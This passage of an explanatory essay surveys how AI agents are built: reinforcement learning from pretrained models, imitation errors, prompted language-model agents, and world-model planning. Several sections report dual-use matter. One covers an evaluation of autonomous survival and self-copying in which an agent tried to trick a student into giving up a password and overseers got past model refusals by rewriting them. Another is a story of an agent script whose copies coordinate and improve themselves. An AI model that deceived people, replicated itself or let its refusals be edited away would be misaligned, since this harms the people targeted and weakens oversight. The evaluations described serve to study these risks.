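They also dropped the division by $s$ in that stage. When only one of 16 attempts succeeds, dividing by $s$ gives it an advantage of 3.75 whether the judge gave it full marks or a doubtful 0.1, so a grading error can count as much as a real solution. In a paired test on held-out questions, the version without the division scored 55.8 to 64.8, and the version with it scored 49.7 to 58.7.

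### The first success

A few groups with no successes do no harm, but training can't start if every group fails. How likely that is depends on the initial policy. If the earlier 30-step booking took only 20 steps, again with ten options at each, a policy that picks at random would succeed once in $10^{20}$ attempts. A policy that is right 70% of the time at each step would succeed with probability $0.7^{20}$, or about once in 1,250 attempts.

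| Chance of the right choice at each step | Full runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| 10% (random) | 1 in $10^{20}$ |
| 50% | 1 in about a million |
| 70% | 1 in about 1,250 |
| 80% | 1 in 87 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 |

In their reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 4,096 attempts per round. At that rate, the 70% policy would succeed about three times a round, while the random one would need about $2\times10^{16}$ rounds to succeed once. Progress also speeds up once it begins, because a modest improvement at each step multiplies the number of successes.

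The example makes exploration look harder than it often is. Real tasks usually have more than one solution, and a user who clicks the wrong thing can go back. A designer might also reward each correct choice, in which case a random policy would need about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. The argument is strongest when reward comes only at the end, or when an untrained policy is unlikely to reach even the first rewarded step.

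### Agents before language models

Researchers tried to build general agents before they had good language models. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described these attempts in *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview with Patel. After deep RL agents learned to play Atari games around 2013, much of the field, including OpenAI, spent several years training agents on games. Karpathy calls this a misstep. He wanted something more like an accountant, and he didn't see how games would lead to one. His own project, part of OpenAI's Universe, tried to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse.

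He now thinks that project was far too early. An agent that hits keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it uses a great deal of computation and learns nothing. He also says the networks lacked the useful internal features (representations) that pretraining provides. Developers now train agents to do much the same work on computers, but they start from a language model.

Rewarding partial progress could ease the first of these two problems, but a network with random weights still couldn't read. It would have to learn what "sold out" means from a reward of one number per run, which would be slow even if successes were common.

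Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A zebra can run minutes after birth because evolution built the skill in. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a model to imitate the internet, which also gives them a starting point for RL. Patel objected that evolution gave animals a way of learning more than knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining provides both, and that he would like to remove much of the knowledge. He suspects that models rely on it too heavily and so do poorly when a task is unlike anything on the internet. Karpathy partly agrees with Sutton here, but he would still start with pretraining.

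### Minecraft and StarCraft

OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) later compared RL with and without pretraining in the video game Minecraft. The agent had ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, using the same mouse and keyboard controls as a human player. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes. Even collecting a log from a tree right in front of the agent takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent with a 50% chance of attacking at each step would manage this about once in $10^{18}$ tries.

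Videos of people playing the game are plentiful, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. The team hired people to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged their keys, and trained a network to infer the keys from the frames before and after each action. They used this network to label 70,000 hours of video from the web and trained a policy to imitate the players in it. They then trained the policy further with RL, rewarding it for each item on the way to the pickaxe.

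| Where RL started | How far the agent got |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward; it never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Imitation of the 70,000 hours | It mined iron ore and built furnaces but didn't learn to smelt iron |
| The same, then imitation of videos about the early game | It made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| As in the row above, but with no penalty for leaving the imitated policy | It stalled at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

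Human players with the same goal made the diamond pickaxe 12% of the time and the iron pickaxe 57% of the time. The best agent made the iron pickaxe over 80% of the time. The agent that started with random weights failed, even with rewards along the way, because the early steps were too hard to complete by chance. This was one RL algorithm in 2022, so it doesn't prove that no agent can learn Minecraft from scratch.

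The last row is relevant to Han and colleagues' finding that, in Go, an agent was held back by a penalty for moving away from the policy it had learned by imitation. In Minecraft, the penalty helped. Baker and colleagues think that without it, the agent forgot skills such as making a wooden pickaxe while it was still learning to chop wood, before it could use those skills to get reward.

DeepMind had faced a similar difficulty with AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report that the agent had about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. It first learned to predict players' actions in recorded human games, and this alone put it above 84% of ranked players. RL against a league of other versions of itself then raised it above 99.8%.

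In StarCraft, as in Go, an agent can get reward by playing against itself, but it can still fail to find good strategies. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will do worse at first if it starts building aircraft, and random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them properly. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a summary for general readers, says there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies without some prior knowledge.

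The researchers tested how much the human games contributed in a simplified setup, with one map and a fixed budget of training steps. With no human data, the agent reached an Elo rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" opponent. Imitation alone reached 936. RL that started from the imitating agent reached only 1,020, but adding a penalty for straying from human play raised this to 1,400, and using human build orders as well raised it to 1,540. Most of the gain from RL therefore depended on both starting the agent from human strategies and keeping it close to them. A longer run without human data might have closed some of the gap.

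Neither of these agents was a language model. They imitated people playing the same game, which is a better guide to that game than general text would be. The case for language models also requires evidence that general text helps an agent act. Chang and colleagues' results and Karpathy's account support this for computer work, where much of what the agent sees and does is text, but they are weaker evidence about robots.

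### When a good base model is necessary

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a version of the exploration argument. They measure a base model by its coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{x,\,y}\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a complete response, and $\pi^{*}$ is the policy with the highest expected reward after subtracting a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from the base model to get a good one. If the best policy for the 20-step booking nearly always chooses correctly, the coefficient is about 1,250 for the 70% model and $10^{20}$ for the random one.

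With rewards scaled to a range of 1 and enough features in the model, the theorem gives a choice of two costs. Either the algorithm asks for the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses, or it must draw a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\min\{C_{\text{cov}},\ e^{1/(2\beta)}\}$$

The second term appears because a strong penalty keeps the best policy close to the base model, which makes it easier to find. In the proof, a single hidden response earns the high reward, and the base model rarely produces it. The algorithm can either sample from the base model until that response appears or search for weights that would make it likely. The number of tries the search takes grows exponentially with the number of features.

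The theorem assumes that training only reweights the base model's responses according to a linear function of fixed features, much like training only the last layer of a network. It also assumes that the algorithm can get responses only by sampling from the model. The bound is for the worst case, so some tasks are this hard, but booking a train may not be one of them.

Foster and colleagues also make clear that the benefit of good coverage is computational. An algorithm called XPO, which deliberately tries informative responses, can learn from a number of rewards that doesn't depend on coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Ordinary methods that sample from the current policy need more rewards and more computation when coverage is poor.

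An algorithm can partly avoid the bound if it can return to intermediate points in a response and explore from there, and if the best policy has a suitable step-by-step form. The work required then depends on coverage at each token. For the booking, that coverage would be 10 for the random policy and about 1.4 for the pretrained one, a much smaller difference. A simulated railway site could let the algorithm go back in this way, but a real one generally won't let a customer undo a purchase and try again.

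### Small agents with a large teacher

An agent can get a good starting policy from a language model without inheriting its weights. In *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026), agents of 5 to 50 million parameters started with random weights. Each agent first learned to copy the successful runs of a language model with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and only then trained by reward, though the paper describes the agents as trained from scratch.

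In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, agents trained only to copy demonstrations reached 8.6 to 8.7 achievements per episode when given the most demonstrations. A 5-million-parameter agent that started RL from a smaller set of demonstrations reached 14.3, above its teacher's 12. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a 10-million-parameter agent completed 67.2% of tasks, compared with its teacher's 70%. In household tasks where the agents had to ask about missing details, they beat their teacher on tasks they hadn't seen in training.

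These results show that a specialised agent can be tiny and can outperform the model it copied. They don't show what reward alone could achieve, because every RL run began with an agent already trained by copying. In terms of the exploration argument, the language model's demonstrations still supplied the first successes.

### Why developers would turn a predictor into an agent

A developer might prefer not to make an agent at all. It could stop at a system that answers questions and leave the acting to people, as nahoj suggested. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to think developers won't stop there.

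One reason to train a language model to act is economic. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up part of a process helps only as far as the remaining parts allow. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double its speed. As the software improves, the person causes a growing share of the delay and eventually of the mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the people at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own errors, including misclicks. Customers also tend to want results more than advice, as when someone asks about trains to Venice because they want to go there.

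Gwern's other reason is that acting also makes a system better at answering questions, because it can choose what data to learn from, how long to compute and when to look something up. He adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to refrain. That comparison leaves out how efficiently each can be trained. A model that predicts text gets a training signal at every token, whereas a coding agent may run a hundred commands before it gets a single score. Most of a system's knowledge could therefore still come from prediction even if the finished product is an agent, which is how Chang and colleagues built their model.

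Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move towards agents, but he expects the pressure for it to continue. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories are making AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. It adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent anyway.

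A language model that acted well when prompted would also satisfy these incentives. The reason to still train it to act is reliability. In the 20-step booking, raising the accuracy of each choice from 70% to 90% increases the chance of success from one in 1,250 to one in eight, which would be too low for a travel agency.

Incentives also affect whether developers will abandon language models for another design. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander responds to people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted $T$ years a $T/(T+t)$ chance of lasting at least $t$ more. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine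 more years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

A single interval is weak evidence for a forecast, though Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers will make the wait shorter than the rule suggests. His other argument is more relevant to which kind of agent comes first. He thinks the leading laboratories won't risk their resources on a different paradigm as long as larger language models keep giving better results. If progress stalls, he expects them to spend a few months trying existing alternatives and then apply their computing power to whichever works.

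The first part of that favours a language model with further training, if these models keep improving until one can get around in the world and keep itself running. If they stall before then, the second part implies that a design like Sutton's could quickly overtake them. Some investors are already funding an alternative through Silver's company, without waiting for a stall.

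## The case that a language model can act without being trained as an agent

A model trained only to predict text might still act as an agent, as nahoj suggested, because people usually write for a reason. A network will predict a traveller's emails to a railway better if it has learned what the traveller wants and what they believe about the trains. If it can do this for a real traveller, it can probably do it for an invented travel agent too. When the invented agent decides to click on a fare, a scaffold can carry out the click.

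### From authors to characters

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a writer as someone with beliefs and desires who forms an intention to communicate something and writes it down. A language model receives only the words. But the writer's beliefs affect every later sentence, so a model that can infer them from the opening will predict the rest better.

Andreas tested this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both sets, contradictions included. Each of the 10,000 articles consisted of ten statements its author believed, without identifying the author. Andreas trained a small network to predict this text. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state 98% of the time. The network as a whole had no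 consistent beliefs, but when Andreas started it in the average state for the first type of author, it wrote like someone with consistent beliefs, producing that type of author's statements 89% of the time.

Andreas also cites an example with real text, a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. The network had developed a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. Researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing the value of that unit.

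In 2022, forum writers turned this idea into a general account of language models. They describe the network as a simulator and compare it to the laws of physics, which govern people but don't have people's aims. In their account, any agent is a character in the text. The same network can portray a ticket clerk or the thief who robs him, and it will stop portraying either one when the scene changes. A user can therefore get an agent by writing a prompt instead of designing one. The network's predictive ability limits how competent a character can be, but a strong network can still portray a fool.

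Andreas made the more modest claim that pretraining on text is a good starting point for building an agent, whereas nahoj's scenario requires it to be nearly enough. He thought the models of 2022 captured only narrow parts of what an author believes and wants, and lacked much of what an autonomous agent needs, such as a way to form long-term memories or solve planning problems. He expected some of these gaps to require new kinds of model.

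### One turn of the loop

Gao's *Building AGI Using Language Models* (2020) sketched a complete agent of this kind two years before nahoj asked the question. The program would prompt the model for possible actions in the current situation and the consequences of each, then search the predicted outcomes for a good plan. It would then have the model break the chosen action into smaller ones until they could run as code. Gao presented this as a thought experiment because GPT-3 wasn't good enough at predicting the world.

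The agents that people built in 2023 were mostly simpler, and asked the model directly for the next action. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe a typical loop. Applied to the train to Venice, one turn of it would go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the goal, the available actions and a record of everything so far. The record ends with a page that lists a fare of 79 euros.
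2. The model continues the text with some reasoning. The date is right and the fare is under 100 euros, so the next thing to do is select it.
3. The model writes an action, in this case a click on the button beside the fare.
4. The scaffold stops the model, reads the action and performs it in a real browser.
5. The scaffold adds the action and the resulting page to the record, and calls the model again.

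With a base model, the scaffold needs to stop the model after the action and insert the website's real next page. A record of a booking contains the website's pages as well as the customer's clicks, so a base model would otherwise go on to write the next page itself, probably one on which the booking succeeds.

The model's weights stay the same throughout, so anything the agent finds out has to remain in the record. The simplest agent that Kinniment and colleagues tested dropped the earliest entries in the record when it grew too long.

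A model might even write the loop that calls it. Veedrac (2022) tells a story in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* about a very good text predictor that has no wants, no memory between calls, and no ability to plan beyond about ten seconds of human thought. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short script that calls the model for a list of ideas, calls it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

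In the story, the user doesn't run the script, but Veedrac imagines what might happen if they did. The script might crash or place some unwanted orders, or its copies might begin to coordinate and improve the program they belong to. The model wrote an agent because its training had made it good at answering questions, and an agent was a good answer to this one. None of this would require the model to have a hidden wish to become an agent.

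This makes nahoj's scenario stronger, since here the user doesn't ask for an agent. It is still only a story, and it assumes the model can write code that works in the real world. One commenter on the essay objected to treating agency as independent of optimisation power, calling this clearly false on any reasonable definition of the terms. A model that can write such a script on request arguably already has much of what makes an agent effective, but that affects how we describe the model, not whether the script would work.

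It would work only if the model could continue the record sensibly many times in a row, and there are serious reasons to doubt that a pure predictor can.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent makes the wrong choice 1% of the time, and any wrong choice ruins the task. The probability that it gets through 100 steps without a mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

Imitation can make matters worse, because a mistake may take the agent somewhere the expert never went. If the clerk in the training data never opened the page for group bookings, the data don't show how to get out of it, and one wrong click can lead to many more. In 2010, the computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Let $H$ be the number of steps, each worth up to one point, and let $\epsilon$ be how often the imitator $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^{*}$ in situations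 that the expert actually meets. In the worst case, the imitator's expected shortfall grows with the square of the length:

$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim \epsilon H^{2}$$

One factor of $H$ is there because the imitator has $H$ chances to slip, and the other because a slip can spoil all the remaining steps. If $\epsilon$ is 1% and the imitator earns nothing from its first slip onwards, it loses about half a point on a 10-step task and about 37 points on a 100-step task, which is about 70 times the loss for ten times as many steps.

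However, an agent can often recover from a mistake, for example by going back a page. If every mistake takes three steps to repair, the agent loses about 3 points on the 100-step task instead of 37, and the loss grows only in proportion to the task's length. A language model may be better at recovering than a network that has copied a single clerk who never made mistakes, because people often write about noticing and correcting their mistakes.

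The bound is also too pessimistic for some networks trained in the way language models are. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitators that maximise the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, as in pretraining. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and one of the policies the network could learn matches the expert exactly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

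$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $R$ is the most reward a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network could learn. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose there are a million possible policies and 1,000 recorded bookings, and booking the right ticket earns a reward of 1. Then with 95% confidence, the imitator's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the clerk's, whether a booking takes 20 steps or 200.

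The older analysis counts mistakes one step at a time and then multiplies by the length of the run. The log-likelihood of a run is the sum over its steps, so maximising it fits the probability of the whole run. With enough recorded runs, the imitator is unlikely to depart from the expert at any step, and when it never departs, it does as well as the expert. This relies on the network using the same weights at every step, as language models do. If it had to learn a separate rule for each step, the result would again depend on the length, through $|\Pi|$.

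Foster, Block and Misra found that longer episodes didn't increase the imitator's loss when it controlled a simulated walking figure or played an Atari game. Longer episodes did increase the loss in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences need a more complex network.

Internet text doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because its writers don't all make the same choice in the same situation and no network reproduces their choices exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proves that when no available model fits the data, training with any objective of the next-token kind can produce an error larger than the best available model's by a factor at least proportional to the length. The data contain enough information to avoid this, but next-token prediction can't make full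 use of it. Compounding errors are therefore a problem for language models, though in many cases they grow more slowly than the square of the length.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how errors build up in practice. They gave models a list of common words with a number for each. Each turn, they named a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

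The models also became less accurate as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and making the models larger didn't help. We would expect this if the network is portraying an author, because a text full of mistakes suggests a careless author who will make more of them. Sinha and colleagues similarly explain that training to predict the most likely continuation makes a model continue as it began. They found no such effect in models trained to reason at length before answering.

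Small gains in accuracy at each step also compound over a long task, as in the 20-step booking. If an agent completes each step with probability $p$ and cannot recover from errors, it has an even chance of finishing a task of $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A slightly better predictor could therefore make a much more useful agent.

### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

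A record can mislead a predictor even if it contains no mistakes. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A network trained on recordings that leave out what the expert knew learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the network chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%.

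The network conditions on its own action when it should treat that action as an intervention. If you see the expert open box 1, you should condition on that and infer that the prize is in box 1. If you open box 1 yourself without knowing where the prize is, you have intervened, and you learn nothing about the prize from your choice. In symbols, $P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1$ but $P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\tfrac12$, where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that someone sets the action independently of the hidden fact.

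One might hope that the agent would learn better from the results of its actions. In another example from the same paper, there are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the network, which doesn't know, plays machine 3 and wins nothing. Bayes' rule then gives the following beliefs:

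| How the network treats its own choice | Weight for machine 3 being best | Total weight for the other four | Belief that machine 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| As evidence (conditioning) | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 4 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 33% |
| As its own act (intervening) | 0.25 | 4 × 0.75 = 3 | 8% |

The network that conditions on its own choice becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. The conditioning version settled on the best machine in only one run. In another, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although the machine paid out five times. The intervening version was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each run.

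A language model used to book tickets could make the same kind of error. People who write that they have a confirmation usually do have one, so a model that has written that it has one may continue as if the ticket existed.

Ortega and colleagues propose a fix they call counterfactual teaching. During training, the network chooses an action, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then shows what they would have done. Training makes the expert's action more likely in that situation, but the run continues from the network's own action. The network thus learns to imitate the expert without treating its own past actions as evidence about the hidden fact.

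However, this requires an expert who can respond to whatever the network does. A recording can't replace the expert, because it doesn't show what would have happened once the network departs from it. Switching to another recording that begins with the network's action doesn't help either, since the hidden fact may have been different in that one. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem and point out that a larger dataset wouldn't solve it.

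In many tasks the delusion does little harm. If the observations reveal the hidden fact, the agent's own actions add no further evidence about it. For example, a model that expected seats to be available will usually correct itself when it sees a page marked "sold out". The danger is greatest when feedback is vague or late, as when an agent sends an email and gets no reply for a week.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that retraining the model on its own runs can also remove the delusion, without an expert. In those runs, the model's choices no longer match a fact it couldn't see, so it learns that they aren't evidence of that fact. But this means training the model on the results of acting, which nahoj's scenario was supposed to make unnecessary.

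### Better than the people it learned from

A network trained to predict people can do better than the people it learned from. Even if it couldn't, that would hardly matter for the answerer's test, which only requires getting around nearly as well as a person.

A language model can outperform the people it learned from by averaging out their mistakes. Suppose many clerks each click the wrong button 20% of the time, but on different occasions. A good predictor will give the right button a probability of about 80% every time. If the scaffold always takes the most probable action, the agent will make none of the clerks' mistakes. This fails when people tend to make the same mistake. Andreas describes a set of questions that researchers chose because the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, larger models did worse on these questions than smaller ones.

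A prompt can also improve a model's answers by attributing them to a better author. On the same questions, a model gave true answers about 38% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 58% of the time when the prompt said that a Professor Smith had answered after careful thought. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, the share fell below 20%. The model evidently had knowledge that it didn't use by default, though it still got 42% of the questions wrong with the professor prompt.

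One can also train the model on runs labelled with their results and then prompt it for a run that succeeds. Douglas and colleagues analyse this method with a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that begins with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

Players who choose at random win 37.5% of their games. Among the games they win, only a third begin with a diamond, because most players who start with a diamond go on to spoil it. A perfect predictor prompted for a win will therefore begin with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would play the remaining cards correctly. It acts as though a less competent player were going to take over after the first move. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. They prove that repeatedly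 retraining the model on its own runs brings it to the best strategy in the end:

| Player | Begins with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the training data | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model trained on them and prompted for a win | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining on its own games | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

Before any retraining, the model wins far more often than anyone it learned from. It is also too cautious, and a larger model trained on the same games would be just as cautious, because its predictions about the random players are already correct. This excess caution should be worst in tasks where success requires many good moves in a row, and the answerer described plans to keep a program running in those terms. Ordinary text also seldom has a label showing whether the writer's plan worked.

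### How prompted agents did in 2023

People began testing the idea widely once GPT-4 came out in March 2023. AutoGPT, an open-source scaffold that the developer Toran Bruce Richards released the same month, let anyone type in a goal and have GPT-4 divide it into steps and carry them out. It attracted a great deal of interest, but users soon complained that it tended to get stuck repeating the same steps.

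Kinniment and colleagues, at the organisation now called METR, tested more carefully how close such agents were to surviving without human help. They defined surviving as being able to earn money, buy computing power with it, install themselves on new machines and change strategy when one fails. This definition is close to the second half of the answerer's test. They built four agents, three with versions of GPT-4 and one with Claude, and gave them 12 tasks that should all be easier than surviving without help. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to setting up another language model on a rented server.

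The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they couldn't deal with difficulties along the way. In one task, an agent had to trick a student, who had agreed to take part, into revealing a university password. The agent performed more than a hundred actions, but it researched someone else with the same name and tailored its email to that person.

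The models also refused some tasks. A human overseer then rewrote the refusal as a promise to make a plan, and the model usually carried on from there. The overseer had to do this for about 6% of the agent's actions in the password task. So a character's intentions were quite easy to change by editing the text, as the simulation view predicts, but its competence was much harder to change.

The developers of GPT-4 and Claude had already trained them to be helpful and to refuse unethical requests, so the models weren't pure predictors. But they had received little of the later training on long tasks, so they reasonably approximate nahoj's scenario. They clearly failed the test, but Kinniment and colleagues expected that further training could make the same models much more competent, and wouldn't rule out success by models trained with about 100 times as much effective computation.

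### What prompting has yet to show

Agents handle long tasks much better in 2026 than they did in 2023, but developers have generally used reinforcement learning to train them for such work. Their success therefore doesn't show how well the same base models would do with only a prompt. To find out, one would have to compare a base model with its reinforcement-trained version in the same scaffold, with prompts written equally carefully for each.

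In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, DeepSeek-V3, answering at once, couldn't manage even four additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-R1, which comes from the same base model but learned by RL to reason at length, managed more than 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5, another reasoning model, managed more than 2,100. The comparison is only partial, because some of the gap between the DeepSeek models comes from R1 being able to write out its working, and V3 had also had some reward training. The task also involves no choice of actions. Still, the result suggests that RL can supply much of the reliability that a long loop needs.

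Some forum writers take the weakness of prompted agents as evidence that base models haven't learned to act well. If they had, the argument goes, someone would have found a prompt that brought it out by the time of GPT-4, much as "let's think step by step" quickly improved models' reasoning. Others reply that prompting never brought out long, productive reasoning either. That took RL, after which about 1,000 worked examples were enough to bring it out in another model. The ability to act could also be present in base models and just as hard to bring out by prompting.

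The reply is good, and it means failed prompts are weak evidence about what a base model has learned. But it doesn't help nahoj's random user, who is prompting the model without training it.

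## The case for planning with a learned model of the world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks a system should learn mostly by predicting what happens in the world, rather than from text or reward. It would start by watching, as babies do before they can pick anything up, and then learn how its own actions change what happens. It would plan by searching for actions whose predicted result meets its goal.

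LeCun made the case to computer-vision researchers in September 2026, in a talk translated in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. He measures intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how many kinds it can learn. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, but developers with billions of hours of recorded driving still can't train a car to drive itself everywhere by imitation. LeCun said that imitating huge amounts of data is the only way anyone trains agents today. His claim leaves out the reward training that most developers now add, though it also takes far more practice than a teenager needs.

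He also compared the amount of data in text with the amount a child sees. All the public text on the internet comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. A child's optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying roughly a byte per second, so a four-year-old has already received about that much data through the eyes. But most bytes of video nearly repeat earlier ones, while text records what people thought worth writing down. The comparison is also an argument against training on text alone, but developers can train language models on images and video.

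### Predicting a description instead of a picture

The term "world model" has become vague. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together, among other things. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that it can now stand for everything current AI lacks, and that nobody knows what such a model should represent (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*).

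LeCun proposes a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns each video frame into a list of numbers that describes it, and a second network predicts the description of a missing or future part. The description can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. A video generator has to fill in every pixel of the next frame, even when that frame depends on something the current one doesn't reveal, such as whether somebody is about to walk into the room.

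The encoder could make prediction trivial by describing every frame the same way. To prevent this, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained its predictions to match the output of a second copy of the encoder. The second copy's weights slowly followed the first's, and the prediction error couldn't change them directly.

### One step of the planning loop

V-JEPA 2 is the best-documented test of LeCun's proposal on a robot. The team at Meta trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, which contains no record of anyone's commands. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of robot arms that people operated remotely. The recordings included failures, and the team used no labels for task or success. The predictor learned to predict the encoder's description of the next frame from its description of the current frame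 and the gripper's movement.

To move an object, the system needs a picture of the desired result. It then repeats the following steps:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into descriptions, $z_k$ and $z_g$.
2. The planner draws several hundred candidate movements at random.
3. The world model predicts the description that would follow each candidate.
4. The planner measures how far each prediction is from the goal.
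5. It draws new candidates close to the best ones and repeats the comparison, for ten rounds in all.
6. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

The distance in step 4 is called an energy. For a sequence of $T$ actions it is

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T})=\lVert P(a_{1:T};\,s_k,z_k)-z_g\rVert_1$$

where $s_k$ is the gripper's position, $P$ is the world model's prediction, and the bars add up the absolute differences between the two descriptions. Even when the planner considers a longer sequence, the arm makes only the first movement before planning again, so the next plan starts from what actually happened.

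Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model pretrained on over a million robot runs, which they trained further to imitate the same collection of recordings. Each figure below is the average for the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

| Task | Octo (imitation) | V-JEPA 2 (planning) |
|---|---|---|
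| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

They also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never managed to pick up an object and place it. This supports LeCun's preference for predicting descriptions, at least when computing time is limited.

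The results provide less evidence about planning in the ordinary sense. For the pick-and-place tasks, the team gave the system three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The system switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one movement ahead. The people who chose the pictures had therefore done most of the planning. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. They also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well.

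### AMI Labs in 2026

LeCun left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), a company in Paris. He told followers he wanted systems with lasting memory that understand the physical world and can plan complex sequences of actions, according to Fortune (2025). AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its first partner is Nabla, which makes software for doctors, and heise online's *World model instead of LLM* also mentions plans to work with manufacturing and robotics companies.

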